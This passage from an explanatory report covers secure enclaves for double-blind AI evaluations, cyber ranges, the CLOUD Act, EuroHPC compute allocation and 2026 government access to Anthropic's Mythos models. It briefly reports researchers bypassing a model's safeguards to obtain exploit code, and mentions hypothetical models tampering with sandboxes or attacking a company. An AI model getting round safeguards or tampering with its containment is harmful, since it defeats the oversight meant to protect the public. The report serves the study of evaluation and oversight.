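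CITADEL Range is the most expensive of these efforts. In its award decision, the European Commission (2025) put the total cost at about €60.4 million and granted €48 million of that from the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research and development. CR14, the Estonian state foundation, coordinates the project. CybExer (2026), which leads its AI work, says the project runs from November 2025 to May 2029 and has 39 organisations from 18 member states. KIOS CoE, a Cypriot research centre and fellow partner, counts 36 partners from 19 states and says more than 19 defence ministries are contributing money.

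The partners plan to develop a set of components that each country can plug into the ranges it already has, rather than build another range. The components include AI systems that play the attacker, the defender and the moderator of an exercise. About a year into the 42-month project, they are still at the planning stage.

All these projects mainly train people, but a related one is for testing equipment. The European Commission's *Federated Advanced Cyber physical Test range* (2023) describes a €29.7 million project, led by the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg, to create common tools for testing systems that combine software with physical machinery.

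### Accreditation, separation and contracts

Linking ranges brings outside software and users closer to each party's secrets. Governments and companies protect those secrets with official approval, technical barriers and contracts.

Security accreditation is a security authority's decision that a particular system may handle information up to a given classification. CR14's NATO accreditation is one example. The authority approves a system with its existing connections, so it must reconsider its approval before the system is linked to a foreign range, even if that range is also accredited. The EU Council's 2013 rules on classified information require each system to treat any connected system as untrusted and to control what passes between them.

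CITADEL Range is supposed to make this easier. Belgium's Royal Military Academy lists cross-border classified exercises among the project's subjects. It also mentions an EU-wide accreditation framework for ranges and trainees, which certifies what a range or a person can do but does not authorize anyone to handle secrets.

Virtual machines usually separate users who share a computer. A program called a hypervisor keeps these machines apart, which protects the users from one another but not from whoever controls the hypervisor. Newer processors also address that risk. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes AMD's version, in which the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key and stops a malicious hypervisor from rearranging that memory or restoring old contents.

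Contracts also help protect each party's secrets. In EU and US law, a trade secret loses its protection if the holder doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that lends out a model will want non-disclosure terms whether or not it trusts the tester. Testers also have secrets, mainly their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, lists the two older safeguards: contracts, and "zero-logging" arrangements, under which the developer keeps no record of the questions.

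A contract offers a remedy after a leak, but only if the tester finds out about it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect testers' secrets particularly badly. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong signs that about half had been trained on leaked test questions. This can happen without cheating, because questions that pass through a developer's systems can end up in training data by accident.

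### A private test on a private model

Testing an AI model normally puts one side's secrets at risk. Either the tester sends its questions to the developer's servers, or the developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could copy. Confidential computing is an alternative that processes data inside a protected area of hardware, called an enclave, which keeps the data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator can't read it.

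Enclaves do two jobs, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls isolation and remote attestation. Isolation keeps the rest of the computer out. Attestation lets someone far away check what software is inside. It works roughly like this:

- During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
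- As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
- The chip signs the list of fingerprints together with a fresh random number from the person who is checking, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
- That person compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expected. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, they can work out the right fingerprints for themselves.

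Trask and colleagues build a test for two parties on top of this. The developer has the weights *W* and the tester has the questions *Q*. The enclave computes a result *R* = *f*(*W*, *Q*), and the point is for both sides to agree on *f* without either seeing the other's input. The protocol has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester gathers the questions and the code that evaluates the answers. They confirm that they want to work together.
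2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it, perhaps on a commercial cloud. That party gets a single privilege that the other lacks, which is the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and checks them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can supply a dummy version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.
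5. Both upload their real material and their code. They may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A tool confirms that the blacked-out parts only call functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. Each side then approves or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever side they chose beforehand, or to both.

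The choice in step 7 matters a good deal. A developer that received all of the model's answers could often guess the questions.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial in 2024, in which AISI and Anthropic tested the procedure without sensitive material. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the files, running the test and returning the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that Anthropic could see AISI's evaluation code but not its data.

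The trial with real secrets followed in 2026, using Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from the previous year whose weights Google had not released. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an industry association that publishes benchmarks. The questions had been held in reserve, so no model had ever processed them, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions on content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester could see the weights and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

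Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure but not about the model's safety. It is still very valuable because a company put its weights, and a government its questions, on the same machine, which contracts alone had not achieved. However, the model fitted on a single graphics processor, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters as the next step.

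### Whom each side still has to trust

In theory, a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to conspire to break an enclave. In this trial, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so the testers relied on hardware in Google's data centre to keep their questions secret from Google.

The testers relied on Google in other ways too. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work, so the testers could not inspect all of it or hold it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders can't independently reproduce the individual builds of Google's enclave operating system. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this. The testers were therefore much better protected against an accidental leak than they would have been under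 a contract, but only moderately better protected against deliberate deception by Google.

Google had to trust the enclave to keep the testers away from its weights. Both sides had to trust OpenMined's software, which is open to inspection. They also had to trust the chipmakers, Intel and NVIDIA, because the lowest layers of a processor's software are secret and nobody else can check them.

Physical custody still matters. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider couldn't read an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory, but researchers have broken this kind of protection with a device inserted between the processor and its memory. Two such attacks from 2026, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, are in the reference list of *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology. An attacker would need physical access to the machine, which rules out most outsiders but not the operator's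 staff. Two governments that distrust each other might therefore prefer to keep the machine in a third country, with inspectors from each.

A variant serves people who took no part in a test but may want to rely on its result. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave publishes a signed statement to a public log, tying the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. An institute in another country could then confirm which model produced a score without seeing the weights or the questions.

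Enclaves help less with containment. Trask and colleagues speculate that they could make cybersecurity tests safer, because a model that tampered with its own sandbox would change the fingerprints and halt the machine. But they describe the enclave as taking each fingerprint when the software loads, so catching a later change would require repeated measurement. In the invented case of five countries, the model tampered with nothing, so every fingerprint would have matched. Encryption would also have prevented the operator from looking inside the enclave to find out why traffic was leaving for the company in E.

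### When a state demands data held abroad

Governments can also obtain secrets by ordering a company to hand them over. In 2013 US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Microsoft challenged the warrant and won in an appeals court in 2016. Congress changed the law in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

The result was the CLOUD Act, which obliges providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Act plainly covers cloud companies and may also cover vendors that rent out ranges. The provider has to be within reach of US courts, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the United States.

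Under the Act, officials generally need a warrant to get the contents of a customer's files, including those on foreign servers, and a judge must be satisfied that there is probable cause of a crime. A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and if complying could break the law of a country that has an agreement under the Act. Britain and Australia were the first to conclude one. Where there is no agreement, the provider can still ask the court to weigh the other country's interests. The provider may face conflicting legal obligations, because EU data-protection law doesn't accept a foreign court's order as sufficient reason to send personal data abroad.

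For a shared facility, it therefore matters less where the data is than who can get at it:

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the data in another country | Direct seizure by US police | An order to a US company that controls the data |
| Using an operator outside the reach of US courts | An enforceable US order to that operator | A request through the host state, or the host state's own orders |
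| Encryption with the provider's keys | Reading by thieves who steal the disks | Disclosure by the provider, which can decrypt |
| Encryption with the customer's keys | Disclosure of readable files by the provider | An order to the customer; disclosure of account and billing records |
| An enclave | Reading by the provider during the test, if the hardware holds | Shutdown by the provider; disclosure of when the test ran |

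The CLOUD Act itself doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data. If only the customer has the keys, the provider can comply fully by handing over only encrypted data.

In Singapore's test, for example, a foreign government put confidential questions on a US company's servers, which is the situation in which the Act applies. If the enclave worked as designed, Google had no readable copy to give to anyone, during the test or afterwards, because the chip destroys its memory key when the enclave stops. Isaac and colleagues say that such tests needn't compromise "data sovereignty", usually meaning a state's control over its own data. That is fair about leftover copies, but it depends on an enclave that Google both hosted and verified.

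The same protection can hinder an investigation after an accident. If an enclave erases everything when it shuts down, the host state's police will find nothing on the machine that explains why a model attacked a company, even with a warrant. The parties can avoid this by having the enclave send an encrypted log to storage elsewhere, but they have to decide before the test who will hold the key and which country's courts can order that person to use it.

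## How computing time and test places are shared out

Enclaves and contracts can protect a tester's secrets, but the tester still needs time on a computer. Applicants usually request more time on publicly funded computers than is available, so the owners need rules for choosing among them, and four are common.

Allocation by financial contribution gives each funder a share of the machine's time equal to its share of the cost. Governments like this because they can see what they are paying for, but it leaves out countries that can't afford a stake, however good their researchers are. Under allocation by scientific merit, expert reviewers pick the best proposals, wherever they come from. This favours groups with a track record and experience writing applications. It is also slow, which matters if a developer plans to release a model in three weeks.

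Allocation by public priority favours purposes that officials already recognise as important, such as disaster response or AI safety testing, so it neglects work whose importance they have not yet noticed. Allocation by price is the quickest method, because a buyer only has to pay, but it excludes most universities and probably the AI institutes of poorer countries.

Many facilities also hand out small amounts of computing time first come, first served, mainly to avoid the work of choosing between applicants.

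### How EuroHPC divides a machine's time

EuroHPC, the EU body that buys and owns supercomputers, uses all of these rules, often on the same machine. It first divides time by contribution. Under the regulation that set up EuroHPC, the EU gets time in proportion to what it paid, up to 50 per cent on the most powerful machines and 35 per cent on mid-range ones. The rest goes to the host state. If several countries host the machine, they agree how to split that share.

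The EU's share is then allocated mainly on merit, with reviewers assessing proposals. Successful applicants pay nothing if they are public sector users, small firms working on their own innovations, or companies whose research has EU funding. In return, most users have to publish their results openly, though small firms with private projects don't.

EuroHPC's governing board can waive peer review for projects it considers strategic. For example, EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, the undertaking's register of decisions, shows that in October 2026 the board endorsed giving computing time in 2027 and 2028 to Destination Earth. This EU project aims to build a digital copy of the planet for studying climate and natural disasters.

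EuroHPC can also sell up to 20 per cent of the EU's time on each machine at market prices, and uses the income for running costs. According to the same register, the board cancelled the call for tenders for a machine intended mainly for paying industrial users in November 2026 and approved a new call.

*How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, lists eight ways to apply for the EU's supercomputer time. They differ mostly in how much time they offer and how quickly applicants can get it.

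| Route | What it is for | How EuroHPC chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Seeing how a program performs on a machine, for up to three months | First come, first served |
| Development | Writing and debugging code | First come, first served |
| Regular | Larger research projects | Peer review after a cut-off date |
| Extreme Scale | Projects with exceptionally large needs | Peer review after a cut-off date |
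| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | AI work by universities, public authorities and companies | Review of proposals |
| Playground | Newcomers from industry, for one to three months on one machine | First come, first served, within two working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms with some experience, up to 50,000 GPU hours over three months | First come, first served, within four working days |
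| Large Scale | Firms that need more than 50,000 GPU hours, for up to a year | Evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month |

EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes first-come, first-served access in which applicants do not compete, but a short review checks whether they are eligible and whether their project can technically run.

### The special routes for AI firms

Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale belong to the AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with extra support for AI developers. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* created them and required dedicated access for start-ups and small firms. According to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, these firms get free computing time for innovation work, while other industrial users can buy it.

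Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics, reports in slides on the access policy that industrial AI projects can receive up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's overall share of time. It adds that winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for new technology, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

The 2024 regulation lists testing and evaluating large general-purpose AI models among the main uses of these machines, but it reserves no computing time for safety testing and accepts only proposals "for developing trustworthy and ethical AI". That wording fits a company checking its own model better than an outsider testing whether someone else's model can break into a network. A government AI institute couldn't use the industrial routes and would probably apply under AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, which is open to public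 authorities.

### Which countries' users may apply

Eligibility depends on when EuroHPC bought the machine. Its older machines, including LUMI in Finland, are open to users from the EU and from countries that were associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme up to 2020. EuroHPC lists 44 eligible countries and territories, among them Britain, Switzerland, Israel, Ukraine and Tunisia. For newer machines, eligibility depends on association with Horizon 2020's successor, Horizon Europe, or with the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital infrastructure.

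British users' access to a EuroHPC machine depends partly on which EU programme helped pay for it. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* explains that they can apply for several older machines because Horizon 2020 helped fund them and the Brexit withdrawal agreement preserved British rights under that programme. Britain has also been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024, so its users should meet the newer eligibility test too, unless a particular call excludes them.

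The governing board can admit users from any country, as well as international organisations, by special decision, but it has to justify each case and consider the EU's interests. A Brazilian university, for example, would need such a decision.

In January 2026, the Council of the European Union also dropped the 2021 regulation's requirement that use of the machines focus on civilian applications. This removes one obstacle for a defence ministry that wants to test AI systems on them.

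### From a year's capacity to one applicant's hours

The €400 million machine from the example of EuroHPC's votes can also show how the hours work out. Suppose that it has 10,000 GPUs and that maintenance, faults and gaps in the schedule take up a tenth of the year:

10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 78.84 million GPU hours

The EU paid half, so it gets half the computing time. The three countries could split the rest in proportion to what they paid, which is the obvious arrangement but not compulsory.

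| Party | Contribution | GPU hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 million | 39.4 million |
| Host state | €120 million | 23.7 million |
| Second country | €50 million | 9.9 million |
| Third country | €30 million | 5.9 million |
| Any other EU country | Nothing | None guaranteed |

Researchers in the third country can use its 5.9 million hours and also compete for the EU's 39.4 million. Researchers in a country that paid nothing can only compete for the EU's hours.

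A small firm that tests AI models could receive the largest Fast Lane grant, 50,000 hours. That is 0.06 per cent of this machine's annual capacity, enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. If EuroHPC applied the 30 per cent ceiling for industrial AI to the machine alone, 11.8 million hours would be available each year, enough for 236 grants of this size. If the €400 million covers five years of use, an hour costs about €1 to provide, so the firm would receive free computing time worth roughly €50,000.

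With 23 GPUs, the firm could run a very large model for the whole three months and give it many tasks, but it couldn't train a rival to the leading models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory, which eight of today's larger GPUs can hold.

### Gigafactories and their unsold hours

The planned AI gigafactories would add a lot of capacity, but none has computing time to share yet. The European Commission had planned to open the call for bids in the first quarter of 2026 but opened it on 30 July. The Commission wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

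Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes for over €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion has been committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

The EU and the participating states will get time in proportion to what they pay for the computing hardware. If each pays 17 per cent, together they would get 34 per cent of the hours, and the consortium could use or sell the rest. Price would therefore matter much more than it does on EuroHPC's existing machines. Within the EU's share, public bodies, small firms and fast-growing companies would pay nothing for most purposes, and EU-funded research projects would have guaranteed capacity. The governing board can also write separate rules for security-related projects, and could choose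 to count safety testing among them.

States may donate some of their own computing hours, on gigafactories or older machines, for the EU to pass on mainly to start-ups and small firms. They have little incentive to do so, because the Council of the European Union doesn't count donated hours as a contribution and a state therefore gets no extra votes for them.

### The British and American research resources

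Britain and the United States have national pools of computing for AI research, and both are more closed to foreign applicants than EuroHPC.

The UK's AI Research Resource started with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers at British institutions and small British companies can apply for time through public calls. A foreign university generally needs a British partner to lead the application. When the government announced the resource in 2023, it promised priority access to the body that is now AISI. This is an unusually clear case of public priority for safety testing, though it gives AISI a place near the front of the queue rather than a fixed number of hours.

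The US National AI Research Resource, led by the National Science Foundation, has run as a pilot since January 2024. It mostly pools computing time, data and access to models contributed by federal agencies and companies. Applicants must be based in the United States and can come from universities, non-profit organisations and government laboratories, or from small businesses that already hold federal research grants. Eligibility depends on the institution, so a foreign scientist at a US university may well take part, but a university abroad can't apply.

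The pilot's first round concentrated on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including ways to test models. That gave safety researchers an early advantage, but it didn't give a government testing body a lasting claim on computing time, as Britain does. A separate branch, NAIRR Secure, handles research with sensitive data. By summer 2025, the National Science Foundation had counted more than 400 research teams that had received resources. The figure doesn't show how many computing hours they used or how much of the work was safety testing.

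The American pool has an advantage for testers because a research team could apply there for both computing and models to test. When the pool launched, OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on safety, evaluation and effects on society.

### Places at the EU's testing facilities

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities share out farm fields, hospital equipment and factory lines as well as computing. They opened in 2023 with five years of funding, about half from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and half from the participating countries and organisations. agrifoodTEF has farms and food laboratories, TEF-Health works with hospitals and medical laboratories, AI-MATTERS offers production lines and robots, and CitCom.ai covers city services such as traffic and energy.

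The facilities are mainly for small firms, and the typical user is a company with a nearly finished product. They charge for their services, but public money can cover much, and sometimes all, of a small firm's bill, within the EU's limits on state aid. In effect, they allocate by price, with a discount for the firms the EU most wants to help. Some places are scarce whatever the rules, because a harvesting robot, for example, can only be tested when there is a crop.

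These facilities aren't designed to measure whether an advanced model could attack a network. The Council of the European Union expects AI Factories to cooperate with them, so a firm could develop a model at an AI Factory and test the resulting product at one of these facilities. It is hard to judge whether test places are scarce, because figures for how many companies have used the facilities are much harder to find than figures for budgets and sites.

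### Who gets more processors in the Finnish AI Sandbox

The prototype platform for Finnish companies and universities is much smaller, but its designers had to settle some of the same questions. *AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the project's technical report, proposes levels based on role instead of fixed quotas, which new hardware would soon make obsolete. A researcher gets a fair share of the processors and can run a limited number of jobs at once. A project leader can run larger jobs. An organisation's administrator manages a pool for everyone there and can pass on parts of it. A separate service agreement would set the actual limits, such as GPU hours.

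"Fair share" scheduling is common on shared computers. It moves people down the queue if they have recently used a lot of computing time, so nobody can fill the machine for weeks while others wait.

A project leader who needs more GPU time asks their own organisation's administrator, who reviews the request and is accountable for the decision. The administrator consults the platform's operator about capacity and the security staff about keeping projects separate. Nobody may both request and approve an increase, and every approval goes into a log.

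Requiring an administrator to approve extra time is a sensible check on individuals but a weak one on organisations, because the administrator works for the university or company that wants the time and has little reason to refuse. The operator sees the whole queue but can only advise. If two organisations raise their quotas in the same week and the processors can't serve both, nobody in the proposed table of responsibilities is assigned to choose between them. A steering group with members from universities, companies and the public sector can settle disputes, but it would meet only once a quarter. EuroHPC avoids this problem by dividing the hours between the funders before anyone applies.

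The rules have not been tested under pressure, because the prototype still has no real processors to share out. Waseem and colleagues propose sending everyone involved regular reports on usage and decisions, which would at least let a company see whether a competitor was getting more than its share.

### Does sharing narrow the gap between countries?

Supporters of shared computing argue that it lets smaller and poorer countries do work they could never afford alone. EuroHPC provides some good evidence for this. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), local firms in most member states used to have nowhere to get help with supercomputing in their own language. EuroHPC has since set up 33 national competence centres that provide it. EuroHPC JU (2026) counts 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas", smaller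 centres that connect users to a factory elsewhere. The founding regulation also spreads the machines around by generally making a host country wait five years before bidding for the next generation.

The Commission also reports that the EU's share of the world's supercomputing capacity rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 20.8 per cent in 2024. The figure is a poor measure of gaps within Europe, since it would have risen just as much if every new machine had gone to Germany. It covers all the EU machines in the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, regardless of who paid for them. Entry is voluntary, and the big AI companies leave out most of their clusters, so the figure probably overstates Europe's position in AI.

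In the €400 million example, the three contributing countries share half of the machine's time in proportion to what they paid, so a country that can't pay gets none of that half. Only the EU's half can narrow the gap in access between countries. If EuroHPC divided the EU's hours by population, Estonia, with about 0.3 per cent of the EU's people, would get roughly 120,000 GPU hours a year from this machine, a little more than two full Fast Lane grants. If the hours were awarded by peer review instead, Estonian researchers might win ten times that amount or none at all.

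To find out which it is, one would have to compare the hours that users in each country received with the country's population or number of researchers. EuroHPC's board must monitor the time granted per participating state. It can respond to an imbalance by moving time between types of user or by offering training, but the regulation sets no national quotas. The number of centres shows that EuroHPC has widened access, but not that the poorer countries are catching up in use, and merit review could easily favour the countries that were already ahead.

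Sharing within Europe also leaves the gap with the United States largely intact. European chip projects are supposed to reduce what the Commission's evaluation calls a "total dependency" on American high-end processors, but Stan reports that the gigafactories' chips will still be American.

Computing hours may matter less than skilled staff and access to models, which may be scarcer. EuroHPC's choices suggest that this is partly true for staff. It wouldn't need competence centres, or help for newcomers on the Playground route, if researchers everywhere could already use these machines. A shared facility can ease this shortage because a few experts at a computing centre can help hundreds of users.

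For testers who only want to examine an existing model, access to the model is a harder limit than computing time. The Fast Lane's 23 GPUs are enough for much of this work, and a small firm in Estonia could have them within four working days. But the firm could run only models whose weights are public, because the developers of closed models decide who may test them. Someone who wants to train a large model or run thousands of long tests will certainly run out of computing hours first.

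## Which governments may test which models

The developer of a closed model can turn down a government as easily as it can turn down a small firm. Several European authorities learned this in 2026, when they wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic had already chosen who would get it. Much of the dispute that followed was about "access", which officials and journalists used to mean at least four different things.

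### Four things called access

In a briefing, the developer tells officials about the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had only this kind of access in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the BSI's talks with Anthropic gave it some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. A briefing may be enough for deciding which systems to patch first, but officials can't check what they are told, and they hear only about tests the developer thought to run.

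A tester using the public model has the same access as a paying customer. Testing this way shows how well the safeguards hold up, which matters because criminals can be customers too, but it measures the underlying model's abilities poorly. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for danger, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An institute that tested Fable 5 on a cyber range could therefore get a score that partly reflected Opus 4.8's performance.

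Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so a tester can get much closer to the model's full abilities. How much the tester learns also depends on what the developer provides with the model. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers versions from several stages of development, unpublished configurations and data from its classifiers. That material can help testers work out why a safeguard fails. The model itself normally stays on the developer's servers.

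Testers who have the weights can also alter the model. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes open protein models safer, but that the effect may not survive further training, which anyone with the weights can carry out. Developers of closed models rarely hand over their weights, because nobody can reliably take them back. Google did not have to hand over Gemini's weights in the enclave trial.

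| Kind of access | What the tester can find out | What stays hidden | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | What the developer has found and will share | Whether it is right, and whatever the developer never tested | The developer |
| Public model | What customers can get; how well the safeguards hold | What the model could do without them | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
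| Reduced-safeguard model | Something close to the model's full abilities | Its inner workings; the effects of further training | The same |
| Weights | Its abilities, its inner workings and the effects of further training | The training data, and any filters that run outside the model | In practice, nobody |

If a government tests a model before release, the developer can still change the model's safeguards in response to the findings. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that early access isn't better in every way, because tests at that stage often use harmless stand-ins for real tasks and can't establish how useful a model would be in a real operation.

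### Who got Mythos in the spring

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it publicly because it thought the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. It gave the model to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The Decoder reports an inner circle of twelve US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

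Glasswing is mainly a programme for defenders. A bank that uses Mythos to look for security flaws in its own code learns something about the model, but it has no particular reason to measure how dangerous the model would be to others, or to publish the results.

AISI had a reason, and it published its evaluation the following Monday. The rest of Europe was far behind. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, was in regular contact with the company under a voluntary code of practice, but the Commission wouldn't say whether that had included access to the model.

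The Decoder attributes the difference to expertise. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and could pay more than the usual government rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, technical and otherwise, but had struggled to fill important posts, partly because its pay scales were rigid and hiring took months. Laura Caroli, who worked on the drafting of the AI Act, gave a legal explanation, saying that Anthropic hadn't put Mythos on the EU market, so the Act's binding obligations did not yet apply to it. Both explanations could be true, but expertise is a weaker explanation for the BSI, a large technical agency that still got only talks.

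Pressure on Anthropic increased in May. The European Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing on 6 May, but it declined, citing short notice. At the hearing, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed that talks had not led to access. Thirty MEPs from six political groups also wrote to the Commission that month, asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get the model.

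OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to one of its own models. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission and said the company was also contacting member states. By 1 July the Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

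Soon afterwards, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which would bring the total to roughly 200. At about the same time, it offered ENISA access to Mythos. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a source close to the talks saying that the two sides still had to agree how ENISA would handle the model securely. They were still working on this when the US government intervened.

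### The export controls of June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A report from Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known. The company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. This is fairly strong evidence that the bypass did not unlock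 any capability unique to Mythos, but it comes from the company with the most to lose from the order. It also doesn't apply to Mythos 5 itself, which needs no bypass.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the legal reasoning, which had three parts:

- A 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, allows the department to impose interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security.
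- The department's regulations allow it to inform a single company, by letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The ground here was an unacceptable risk that the technology would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.
- The letter treated remote use of a model as an export. On this reading, Anthropic exported Fable 5 whenever someone in Paris typed a question into it, although the model never left the company's servers.

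Treating remote use as an export was new, and it is probably the weakest part. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

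Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Three diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne that G7 leaders meeting in France that week discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced US models (*Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*).

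The first relaxation came on 26 June and covered only the organisations listed in Annex A to a second letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, all US institutions. They and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

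The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

### Whether foreign government testers lost access too

Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions no exemption for governments. The company described the order as applying to "any foreign national" and removed the models for all users. Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required an individual licence before any export, including "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. AISI's staff would have needed a licence, like anyone else abroad.

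Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and that both models were now unavailable worldwide. She did not say that AISI had kept its own access, though this would have been an obvious way to reassure peers worried about Britain's dependence on US companies. AISI therefore almost certainly lost access to both models on 12 June, although neither the minister nor Anthropic said so explicitly.

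The order didn't name the older Mythos Preview. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, kept access to it throughout, so AISI may have kept access too.

Anthropic withdrew its offer to ENISA before the agency had received a model. An agency spokesperson said that Anthropic had invited ENISA to join Glasswing, then told it on a Friday, the day after the two met, that it would no longer get access. Anthropic could presumably have given ENISA Mythos Preview without breaking the order. It has not disclosed how it decided who kept that model, but Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, and Anthropic may well have been reluctant to add a foreign agency to those with access.

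The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and new safeguards by 30 June. Anthropic trained the new classifier during the shutdown, so at least some CAISI researchers must have been working with Fable 5 or its safeguards while their British colleagues had no access.

### From July to October

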